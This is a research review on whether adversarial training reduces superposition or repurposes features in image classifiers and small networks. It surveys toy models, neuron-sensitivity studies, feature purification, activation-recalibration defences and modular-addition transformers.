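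Attacks can also succeed without superposition. An earlier version of the paper describes a network that adds two numbers modulo a fixed number, using sine and cosine features that lie at right angles. Attacks succeed by distorting those waves. Certified training, which optimises a guaranteed bound on the damage an attack can do, raised robust accuracy at one attack size from 0% to 85%. Larger attacks still worked in the same way, so this network became more robust without dropping the attacked features.

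### Robust training in a toy network

The idea that superposition makes networks fragile comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied a network that only has to reproduce its input:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x is a feature, and each column of W is the direction of one feature in the smaller hidden layer h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so negative biases in b can remove small amounts of interference. If most features are zero on most inputs, few are active at the same time, and the network can fit more of them into h. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to attack.

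In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. They tested whether changing superposition affects robustness and whether changing robustness affects superposition. For the first test, they trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, ranging from every feature always being present to each being present a tenth of the time. Sparser data produced more superposition and more vulnerability, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in such a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and ReLU then sets that reading to zero.

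This intervention changes the data as well as the superposition, though Gorton and Lewis think the change in data should, if anything, have made the sparser networks look more robust. Their second intervention avoids the problem by changing only the training. They trained new networks half on clean and half on attacked inputs, with an L2 budget of a tenth of the input's length. At a given sparsity, these robust networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary network. The robust network responded less, activating about as few features as it did on clean inputs, which is a form of suppression.

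But the robust networks also withstood attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, so the features' arrangement must matter as well as their number. In the three-class example, changing the third direction to (0.71, 0.71) would make evidence for class 3 add equally to the scores of classes 1 and 2. The amount of overlap would be the same, but an attacker could no longer use it to swap those two classes.

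It is also unclear whether the robust networks dropped any features. Gorton and Lewis calculate features per dimension as the sum of all squared weights in W, divided by the number of hidden units. This works as a count if every represented feature has length 1. Stephen Casper, whose 2023 critique Stevinson and colleagues cite, objected that in many networks, multiplying the weights by a constant changes the measure without changing any decision. That objection doesn't apply to this toy network, which uses the same W to write features into the hidden layer and to read them out, so rescaling W would spoil the reconstruction. But shrinking features can still lower the measure as much as dropping them. A hundred features of length 1 in 20 dimensions give a value of 5. Shrinking all of them to length 0.9 gives 4.05, the same as dropping 19 of them.

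### Seventy dropped features

Elimadi (2026) settles that point in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* by measuring each feature separately. The networks again have 100 features and 20 hidden units, and a feature counts as dropped if its column of W is shorter than 0.01. In a first experiment, all features followed the same distribution, and the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one at each of four sparsity levels (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90).

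Elimadi then built data in which some features were more robust than others, multiplying the values of 30 randomly chosen "robust" features by 6 and those of the other 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels, so adversarial training removed features that ordinary training could use despite their small values.

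This experiment shows suppression more clearly than any other on robust training. An attacker can change a dropped input as much as the budget allows and barely affect the hidden layer. Elimadi proposes that the network drops non-robust features because they add to the loss when an attacker disturbs them. In this explanation, superposition also falls because the network has fewer features left to represent.

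However, the design largely determines the outcome. In Elimadi's code, an active feature has a value between the sparsity level and 1 before scaling. At a sparsity level of 0.78, an active robust feature lies between 4.7 and 6, and a non-robust one never exceeds 0.2. The attack budget is a tenth of the input's average length, or about 1.35. All the non-robust features in a typical input have a combined length of only about 0.7, so the attacker can erase them all at once and still have budget left. The same budget can change a single robust feature by only about a quarter. The non-robust features also contribute only about 0.3% of the input's squared length, so the network loses very little by ignoring them. Elimadi acknowledges that the results can be sensitive to the ratio between the two amplitudes. A harder test would be to lower that ratio gradually and check whether features disappear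 one by one, shrink together or stay.

The task matters even more than the amplitudes. Non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, help predict a label, but Elimadi's network predicts no label, and each feature is useful only for reproducing itself. Keeping a fragile feature might help a classifier if it gave the feature less weight or used it only when other evidence agreed. The toy network has little room to do this because W both writes and reads the features, so it can't keep a feature's response at full strength while freely changing its effect. A large negative bias could switch off the feature's own output, but the feature would still interfere with the others and bring no benefit. The experiment therefore shows that robust training can drop features, but it isn't a fair test of suppression against repurposing.

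The first experiment also fits poorly with Elimadi's explanation, which attributes the effect to distinct classes of feature. All 100 features followed the same distribution, so none was inherently less robust than another, yet adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. Competition for space is a better explanation. Under attack, each extra feature causes more interference, so the network has room for fewer, and small differences at the start of training may decide which ones survive. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because the effect appears there consistently, and describes one ordinary and one robust network for each. Repeating the runs with other seeds would show whether the same features disappear each time.

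Elimadi also measured how much each feature overlapped with the others. In the first experiment, the overlaps of each remaining feature added up to around −1, the value for a feature with one exact opposite and no other overlaps. The dropped features had higher sums, which were positive in the second experiment. Elimadi takes this greater interference as a second reason the network dropped them. However, the printed formula, WWᵀ, compares the 20 hidden units with one another rather than the 100 features, though this is probably a misprint for WᵀW. Elimadi also normalises W before measuring. If that means scaling every column to length 1, as values near −1 suggest, then the sums for dropped features are based on the directions of columns that had almost vanished. Those columns may have interfered badly earlier in training, but measurements taken at the end can't show whether they did.

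The result for the features that remained is more certain. Robust training reduced superposition but did not eliminate it, since those 30 features still share 20 dimensions.

### Reconstructing ResNet18

Nobody knows a real image classifier's features in advance, so Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect evidence in ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They used versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, at L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 5 lets the attacker change every colour value by about 3 steps out of 255.

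Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of each of ResNet18's four stages, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. For a given number of active features, the more robust networks consistently had lower reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis argue that an SAE should do worse when a layer has more superposition, because there are more features to learn, more of them are active at once, and they are harder to tell apart. They could think of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower the error.

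A few features may have come to dominate. Suppose two layers each represent 100 features. The features are about equally strong in the first layer, but eight of them account for 90% of the variation in the second. An SAE with eight active features will reconstruct the second layer far better, even though neither layer has dropped any features. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, but that doesn't make the features equally strong. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that untested confounds limit what we can infer about the number of features from the reconstruction error.

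The paper's description of the networks also does not match a standard ResNet18. It gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, and the September 2025 revision keeps these figures, but a standard ResNet18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. The larger numbers belong to the deeper ResNet-50, so either the widths are a mistake or Gorton and Lewis analysed that network. The trend across budgets should hold in both cases, as long as all four networks had the same architecture. The size of the SAEs is uncertain, however, because each had eight times as many features as its layer had channels.

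Gorton and Lewis also counted the SAE features that clean and attacked images activate. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD images activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. In earlier layers, PGD images activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many. This fits the idea that an attack works by disturbing many features at once. The published table has only one set of counts, not separate counts for each training budget, which would have helped to test for suppression.

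A different way of counting gives a less tidy picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also train an SAE, but they measure how evenly the activity is spread over its features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F falls to about 2.6. In toy networks whose features were known, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

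Bereska and colleagues measured the effective number of features in networks trained against PGD at several strengths. Robust training raised this number to as much as double in networks that distinguished two classes, but often lowered it, by up to 60%, in networks that distinguished ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even on ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the later ones, though it rose less in narrower versions of the network. They suggest that networks add features for defence when they have spare capacity and have to drop features when they don't.

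These results show that robust training doesn't always reduce superposition. They don't necessarily contradict the ImageNet findings, since representing 1,000 classes demands much of a ResNet18's capacity, and the account by Bereska and colleagues would then predict a reduction. The rise in the later layers is harder to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis, who saw lower reconstruction error at every stage, though the two groups used different images and measures.

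However, any total is an unreliable measure of whether a network dropped features. A network that drops 70 non-robust features and learns 100 robust ones has 30 more than before, and a network that keeps all its features but concentrates its activity in a few of them has a lower F.

### Are narrow networks more fragile?

Casper's main objection was about the link between superposition and vulnerability in real networks. If narrower layers have more superposition, and superposition makes networks fragile, then a deep, narrow network should be less robust than a shallow, wide one of similar size and performance. But *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that deep, narrow networks were more robust for a fixed amount of computation. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that narrowing the last stage of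 an adversarially trained network could improve its robustness, but that narrowing the first two stages, or narrowing the last stage too far, reduced it.

Critics replied that it isn't obvious why a deep, narrow network should have more superposition than a shallower, wider one. If both learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, the overall amount of superposition might be similar. Casper answered that a thin layer must fit more information into each neuron than a wide layer carrying the same amount. But the layers may not have to carry the same amount, since a deep network may spread its computation over many layers and need fewer features in each. The 2022 study also found no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width alone, so the evidence against the superposition account is modest.

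Bereska and colleagues' results suggest another reading. If narrow networks have to drop features under robust training, a narrow last stage may help by forcing out fragile features that a wide one would have kept. Robustness would then come from having fewer features, even though the layer was still crowded. This is speculation, since neither study of architecture counted features. Casper's argument concerns whether crowding causes vulnerability, but robust training could drop fragile features even if crowding isn't the cause.

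Casper's second point about the early toy experiments was that a network with more features also gives the attacker more features to exploit, which could explain the correlation without interference. Stevinson and colleagues answer this well for their own task with a control that kept one class at right angles to the rest. The attacks did not exploit that class, even though it was still available.

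### Was there superposition in image models at all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire raised a more basic challenge, arguing that researchers had misread their original evidence for superposition in image models. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example, a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who had found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, originally thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says no later neuron reads that combination.

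Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Ordinary architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

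If this is right for image classifiers in general, interference between unrelated features can't be the main reason these classifiers are fragile, and the lower reconstruction error in robust ResNets needs another explanation. Robust networks might, for instance, have coarser features or concentrate their activity in fewer of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, treats the neurons of language models as natural units of analysis. Owen Lewis, one of its co-authors, has now contributed to work on both sides of the debate.

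The essay has already drawn objections, though mostly about language models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 language models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, raises a more relevant objection here. Linsefors expects superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, but not in the neurons inside the blocks. If so, clean neurons would not be evidence against superposition elsewhere. A ResNet has a similar running total, and Gorton and Lewis trained their SAEs on it.

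Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 appear to differ in how crowded their features are, without adversarial training, so comparing them could provide the intervention on a real image model that Gorton and Lewis lacked. If interference makes networks fragile, the less crowded version should withstand larger attacks. If both versions are equally fragile, superposition would be much less likely to be the main cause. Researchers might then find dropped features more easily by following single neurons through robust training and seeing which ones stop responding to the attack.

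## Image classifiers examined neuron by neuron

Between 2019 and 2021, before sparse autoencoders were widely used, several groups compared ordinary and robust image classifiers one neuron at a time. Some measured how much an attack changes each neuron's activation (its response), and others measured how much each neuron changes the output (its effect). Neither measurement directly shows what happened to any individual feature, but if neurons in robust classifiers have a smaller response and no smaller effect, suppression is more likely than repurposing.

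### How far an attack moves each neuron

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured response. Their "neuron" is a whole convolutional channel, and its sensitivity is

σ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / dim F

F(xᵢ) is the channel's grid of activations on clean image i, F(xᵢ′) is the same grid on the attacked image, and dim F is the number of positions in the grid. The formula adds up the absolute differences, divides by the number of positions and averages the result over N images. If an attack changes a four-position channel from (1, 0, 2, 1) to (1, 2, 1, 2), the absolute differences add up to 4 and the sensitivity is 1.

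A network could lower this number just by making all its activations smaller, so Zhang and colleagues also divided the total change by the total size of the clean activations. They computed this ratio on CIFAR-10 for two copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. Under PGD at a budget of 8/255, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 0.1% and a ratio of 1.88 in the last convolutional layer, while the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 37.2% and a ratio of 0.66. At a budget of 1/255, the ratios were 1.08 and 0.11. Adversarial training therefore reduced the ratio about tenfold for weak attacks but only about threefold for the strongest.

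In both networks, the relative change tended to grow from layer to layer. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports a different pattern in vision transformers. It counts the neurons that are among the most active 1% or so only under attack. These neurons are rare in the first three layers, make up 30–40% of the most active group in the middle layers, and become much rarer again in the last one or two.

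To test whether the sensitive channels matter, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels in an ordinary VGG-16 by a factor β. At β = 0.95, the network resisted attacks slightly better than one with the same number of less sensitive channels damped, and clean accuracy was similar. As β fell further, the advantage reversed, and by about 0.7 clean accuracy had collapsed, while the comparison network could still classify images. The sensitive channels evidently carry much of the useful signal. Damping also imitates adversarial training poorly, because multiplying a channel by 0.7 shrinks its clean signal as much as its response to the attack, whereas adversarial training shrinks the response relative to the signal.

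Zhang and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that penalizes differences between the clean and attacked activations of the most sensitive 10% of channels. Accuracy under PGD rose from 37.4% to 39.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.0%. Applying the penalty to a random 10% of channels instead lowered accuracy under PGD to 35.5%. The improvement also held under an attack that uses no gradients, so reducing how much the most sensitive channels change under attack seems to cause a little robustness.

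Internal stability is still not a safe substitute for testing robustness. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej (2026) applied three kinds of adversarial training to small networks on MNIST and found that robust accuracy and the stability of internal representations can rank the same defences in opposite orders. The networks were simple and the task was easy, but the result is enough to refute a general rule that more stable networks are more robust.

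### How far each neuron moves the output

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, also use the word sensitivity, but they measure something else. Their Δ is the smallest change to one neuron's output that makes the network misclassify a given image. For neurons that feed directly into the class scores,

Δ = (score of correct class − score of rival class) / (w_rival − w_correct)

where w_rival and w_correct are the neuron's weights for the two classes. The top line is the decision margin and the bottom line is the neuron's effect on it, so a small Δ marks a sensitive neuron. If the margin is 2.0 and each unit of activation lowers it by 1, then Δ = 2. If repurposing has cut the effect to 0.2 per unit, Δ = 10. No attack enters the calculation.

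On CIFAR-10, Suri and Evans found that Δ had similar distributions in an ordinary and an adversarially trained VGG-19. If robust training worked mainly by weakening the neurons' effects, Δ should have been higher in the adversarially trained network. Together with the fall in response that Zhang and colleagues measured, this similarity suggests suppression, at least in the last hidden layer.

Three problems weaken the inference. Δ depends on the margin as well as the effect, so halving both leaves it unchanged. Suri and Evans plotted rescaled values, which can hide a difference in overall size. Two networks can also have the same distribution even if their neurons with large effects respond to entirely different things.

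Suri and Evans then built an attack that calculates what the network would output if a single neuron shifted by Δ, and searches for an image within the budget that produces this output. The search may also shift other neurons. At a budget of 8/255, targeting the most sensitive neuron fooled the ordinary network on 34.1% of images, and trying the 16 most sensitive neurons one after another fooled it on 99.9%, the same as PGD. Against the adversarially trained network, 16 attempts succeeded on 47.9% of images, compared with 50.7% for PGD. *NAT* (2025) extends the idea to attacks that transfer between networks. It describes 512 attack generators, each targeting one neuron in a single layer of VGG-16, and a step that selects those whose images best fool a second network.

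When Suri and Evans pruned the most sensitive 20% of neurons, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Pruning the least sensitive neurons, nearly half of the total, made almost no difference. This agrees with the damping experiment, although the two groups did not remove the same neurons. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.43 between a channel's response to an attack and its contribution to the wrong answer.

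Suri and Evans also tried to reduce effects directly, by training a network without adversarial examples and penalizing any neuron that had a very large weight or made a very large contribution to a class score. The network reached 92.9% clean accuracy, and PGD fooled it on 49.5% of images, about as often as it fooled the adversarially trained network. But PGD probably overstated the robustness gained from smaller effects alone, because their own figures show two typical signs of gradient masking. An attack aimed at 16 neurons in turn fooled the network on 66.9% of images, and such a narrow attack shouldn't beat a PGD attack that is working properly. Images made to fool an ordinary network also often fooled this one.

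### Response and effect in the same channels

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, compared the weight and activity of each of the 512 channels in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they sorted the channels by their weight for that class, which is the channel's direct effect on the class score, and plotted how active each channel was on clean and attacked images.

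In the ordinary network, clean images mostly activated channels that raised the correct class's score, while attacked images activated channels that lowered it. Adversarial training brought the two patterns much closer together, but around 150 channels that lowered the correct class's score remained far more active on attacked images than on clean ones. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.6% overall, but it varied by class, with 69.0% for cars and 16.7% for cats.

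Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring only how channels respond. Attacks on ordinary networks make channels more active and spread the activity more evenly among them. Adversarial training corrects the excess but leaves activity too evenly spread across channels, so suppression in these networks is only partial.

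### Smoother filters and simpler neurons

Neither a neuron's response nor its effect shows what it detects. To study what neurons detect, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared ordinary and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They trained the robust versions on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3.

Chen and colleagues found that the robust networks' filters were generally smoother. This helps because a smooth filter cancels out perturbations that alternate between neighbouring pixels. For example, a perturbation of +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε across four neighbouring pixels moves the output of a filter with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 by 4ε, but doesn't affect a smooth filter with weights 1, 1, 1, 1. The smooth filter still responds to an overall change in brightness. They measured roughness by total variation,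 which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. The average fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, although the first-layer filters looked smoother.

When Chen and colleagues added random noise to images, the first layer of the ordinary AlexNet passed much of it on, while the first layer of the robust one blocked most of it. This is good evidence that the robust network suppresses fine-grained patterns. It is weaker evidence about attacks, which behave differently from noise. In the ordinary VGG-16 that Zhang and colleagues studied, the relative change caused by noise peaked at the third layer and then dropped suddenly, while the change caused by PGD kept growing.

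Chen and colleagues then labelled each channel with Network Dissection, which compares the regions where a channel is active with regions that people have marked as, say, "dog" or "striped", and gives the channel the label that overlaps best. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the ordinary one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer object-part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs and 40 more for sky. Across the three architectures, 10–15% of the channels shifted towards colours and textures. Channels also became more selective, and in AlexNet the average number of concepts per channel fell from 26.1 to 22.4.

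So these networks both suppress features and repurpose units. They respond less to fine patterns, and some channels that would detect dogs in an ordinary network detect sky or plain colours instead.

Chen and colleagues compared totals for whole networks and did not follow individual channels through training, so the shift is known only for the channels as a group. A ResNet-50 trained on images with scrambled textures also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors, so the shift isn't unique to adversarial training. It may be a general result of making fine texture an unreliable clue.

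A channel's label is a poor guide to its effect on the network's decisions. Networks were tested on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Robust networks classified these by shape 67% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary networks. Yet the robust networks had more texture detectors. Chen and colleagues deleted each channel in turn and counted the decisions that changed. In the ordinary AlexNet, texture channels mattered almost twice as much for decisions based on texture as for those based on shape, but in the robust AlexNet they mattered about equally for both. Texture channels thus had different effects in the two networks, which may be a sign of repurposed features.

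Pictures of what a neuron detects need even more caution. Researchers often describe a neuron by the training images that activate it most, or by a synthetic image optimised to activate it. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) shows that fine-tuning can change both kinds of picture while keeping the network's performance. The fine-tuning raises every channel's activation in a small region around a few target images, while a second loss term keeps the network's outputs close to the original ones. In AlexNet, most channels of the altered layer ended up sharing the same pictures. Yet in the last convolutional layer, each channel's ranking of images by activation stayed much the same, so the channels' behaviour had changed only slightly.

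Adversarial training does not aim to produce misleading pictures, and nothing suggests that it does so on this scale. But the pictures show only what activates a neuron most strongly, and that can change completely while the neuron's other responses stay almost the same. A change in a neuron's pictures after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has been repurposed.

### Feature purification

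Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose that robust training changes every neuron a little and gives none of them a new job. Their theory starts from a simple model of images:

x = Mz + ξ

M is a dictionary of d orthogonal patterns, z lists how strongly each pattern is present, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d patterns appear in each image. The label is the sign of w*·z, where w* gives each pattern's weight as evidence for one class or the other.

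In this model, a robust network would have neurons that each detect one pattern and ignore weak signals. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training comes close to this but leaves something extra in the weights. Many neurons end up, apart from constants, as

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) Σ w*ⱼ′ Mⱼ′

The first term is the neuron's own pattern. The second, which they call a dense mixture, contains a trace of every other pattern.

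Suppose there are 10,000 patterns and 25 appear in each image. Each trace then has a weight of about 0.0025. A clean image of length 1 activates only 25 of the traces, and these partly cancel, adding only about 0.0025 to the neuron's input. An attacker can change all 10,000 patterns slightly, each in the harmful direction, which adds about 0.25 per unit of length, 100 times as much. The mixture of traces is almost the same in every neuron, so these small effects add up across the network. The mixture also does not depend on the random starting weights, so the same perturbation works on other networks.

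The mixture forms because gradient descent repeatedly moves each neuron's weights slightly towards anything that correlates with the label, including the weighted sum of all patterns. Training on clean images leaves the mixture in place because they barely activate it, but removing it lowers the loss on adversarial examples, which do activate it.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training in this setting gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Further training on examples from a one-step gradient attack gives almost perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation up to a similar size. The relative change in the weights during this further training shrinks towards zero as d grows.

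Allen-Zhu and Li summarise this by saying that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones. However, they use "feature" to mean a neuron's weights. The dense mixture is itself a non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, because it agrees with the label on average but a tiny perturbation can flip it. Purification therefore suppresses a feature that was spread thinly over all the neurons, while the neurons keep their main functions. In the toy networks of the last section, by contrast, robust training removed features that had their own directions.

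The theorem can't show that networks prefer suppression to repurposing, because its assumptions largely rule repurposing out. The network has two layers, and Allen-Zhu and Li fix the output weights at 1 throughout, so adversarial training can change what activates a neuron but not how much weight the output gives it. Adversarial training also starts from the ordinary network, which makes small changes more likely than a random start would. The theorem also assumes that the images are sparse. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) notes that if all features are always active, purification of the hidden neurons is unnecessary.

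Experiments on AlexNet and ResNet-34 partly support the theory. Most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training had a high cosine similarity, with 0.8 as the suggested benchmark. But a cosine of 0.8 still allows a new component 60% as long as the whole vector, so "a small part of each feature" describes the theorem better than the real networks. In a plain-language account of the work, Microsoft Research calls the finding very provisional and notes that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity.

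### Suppressing activations or adjusting them

Two defences, Bai and colleagues' CAS and Yan and colleagues' CIFS, try to switch off harmful channels that remain active after adversarial training. In CIFS, a small additional classifier predicts the label from a layer's activations. The gradients of its highest class scores show which channels support the likely labels, and a mask then multiplies the other channels by a number near zero. Yan and colleagues reported a gain of 4 percentage points for ResNet-18 against 100-step PGD. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) argues for scaling individual activations instead of whole channels.

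In 2023, Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, objected that switching activations off throws away information. Their module, FSR, sits between two layers of a network and works in two steps:

- Separation: a small network scores every activation and splits the layer's output into a robust part and a non-robust part. Training pushes the robust part to predict the correct label and the non-robust part to predict the most likely wrong one.
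- Recalibration: another small network computes a correction from the non-robust part and adds it back. Training pushes the corrected part to predict the correct label.

The next layer receives the sum of the robust part and the corrected part. Kim and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, along with their own runs of the two suppression methods:

| Defence | Robust accuracy, 100 steps of PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
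|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 46.37% | 44.11% |
| With CAS | 49.91% | 44.23% |
| With CIFS | 48.17% | 43.94% |
| With FSR, no recalibration | 48.54% | 44.96% |
| With full FSR | 51.02% | 46.41% |

Under PGD, CAS gained 3.5 points and CIFS 1.8. Under AutoAttack, CAS gained 0.1 and CIFS lost 0.2, so most of their apparent benefit came from making PGD less effective. FSR kept a gain of 2.3 points, though it lowered clean accuracy from 85.02% to 81.46%.

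Training without recalibration lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.45 points. In the fully trained network, passing on only the robust part lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, because the rest of the network had learned with recalibration in place. The non-robust part alone gave 28.39% accuracy, which recalibration raised to 44.52%. So the disrupted activations still contained considerable information about the correct class, and a network can learn to use it.

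FSR is designed to repurpose features, so its results don't show that ordinary adversarial training does the same. Some of the gain may also come from the extra layers, which add about 11% to the network's parameters and are trained directly on the labels. When Kim and colleagues removed the separation step and recalibrated everything, the network still scored 45.47%, more than half the way from plain adversarial training to full FSR.

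AutoAttack is the strongest test that Kim and colleagues report, but it was not designed specifically for FSR. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to tailor attacks to them, and concluded that such tailored testing cannot be automated. For FSR, an obvious target would be the network that separates the activations. If an attacker could make it score harmful activations as robust, those activations would reach the next layer uncorrected.

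## Small transformers: how the computation changes under robust training

A neuron's response and effect describe one part of a network at a time. Robust training could leave most neurons largely unchanged and still alter how the network combines them into an answer. Detecting such a change requires knowing the original computation, which nobody does for most tasks. Modular addition is an exception. It works like adding hours on a clock, with the count returning to 0 when it reaches a fixed number n, called the modulus.

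### Adding by rotation

With n = 5, 4 + 3 = 2. A network can learn this by placing the five numbers around a circle, 72° apart, and adding angles. The number 4 lies at 288° and 3 at 216°. Together they make 504°, which points in the same direction as 144°, the position of 2. To represent the position of a number a, the network needs two features:

cos(2πfa/n) and sin(2πfa/n)

The frequency f sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. At f = 2, neighbouring numbers are 144° apart, so 4 is at 216° and 3 is at 72°. These angles add up to 288°, which is again the position of 2. Researchers call these circular representations Fourier features.

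In an idealised version, the network scores each answer c by adding up cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) over its frequencies f. Suppose n = 5 and the correct answer is 2. With f = 1 alone, the answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81. If the network also uses f = 2, the answer 2 scores 2 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. The decision margin rises from 0.69 to 2.5 because the wrong answers that score higher at one frequency score lower at the other.

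Ordinary training tends to produce networks that rely on a few frequencies. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the energy (the sum of squares) in a small transformer's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input numbers. In simpler networks without attention, the top five accounted for about 75%.

Researchers have disagreed about how networks combine the two angles. In the "Clock" account, a transformer multiplies features to get the summed angle directly. In the "Pizza" account, it adds the two points as arrows from the centre of the circle. The combined arrow points halfway between the two numbers, and it is short when they lie nearly opposite each other. For 0 + 2 with n = 5, its length is 0.62 at f = 1 but 1.62 at f = 2. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025)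 found these added arrows in both kinds of transformer, including one that earlier work had classified as a Clock. Such a network would benefit from using several frequencies even without an attacker, since each one gives a weak signal for some pairs of numbers.

### Attacks on the rotation

Two angles together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the network has to map this torus to the circle of possible sums. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* (ICML 2026) uses this geometry to split an adversarial perturbation into a phase-shifting part, which moves a number's point around its circle, and an amplitude-changing part, which moves the point towards or away from the centre.

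In the example with only f = 1, turning the point for 4 by more than 36° changes the answer from 2 to 3. Shrinking the circle can't change the answer, because it scales all the scores equally. But with several frequencies, changing one amplitude alters how much that frequency counts relative to the others.

The study predicts that efficient attacks will target the frequencies the network uses, since it barely responds to any others. Successful PGD perturbations did concentrate on those frequencies. Attacks restricted to them were competitive with PGD, even though PGD had full access to the network's weights. Attacks also transferred between networks to the extent that the networks shared features.

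Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their network had no attention layers and added numbers modulo 113 using about seven frequencies. Each input number was a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. For the sum 0 + 0, PGD changed the answer with a perturbation of L2 norm 0.17. A perturbation they built by hand from waves at the network's frequencies, without gradients, required 0.22. Changing a single entry required 0.97, and random noise required 2.04. None of their attacks transferred to networks with different frequencies. The hand-built attack is good evidence that they had found the actual weakness, since it relied only on their account of the algorithm.

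*Attacking the Representation Manifold* also predicts that adversarial training helps by broadening the range of frequencies the network uses. The five-number example shows why this could work. If each frequency's circle has radius 1, the smallest change to one number's embedding that alters the answer has length 0.59 with f = 1 alone and 1.12 with f = 2 added. Part of this gain comes from the longer embedding, but the attacker still needs a change of 0.79 if both circles shrink so that the embedding's total length stays at 1. However, the network must represent more features, which the study links to a trade-off between capacity and robustness.

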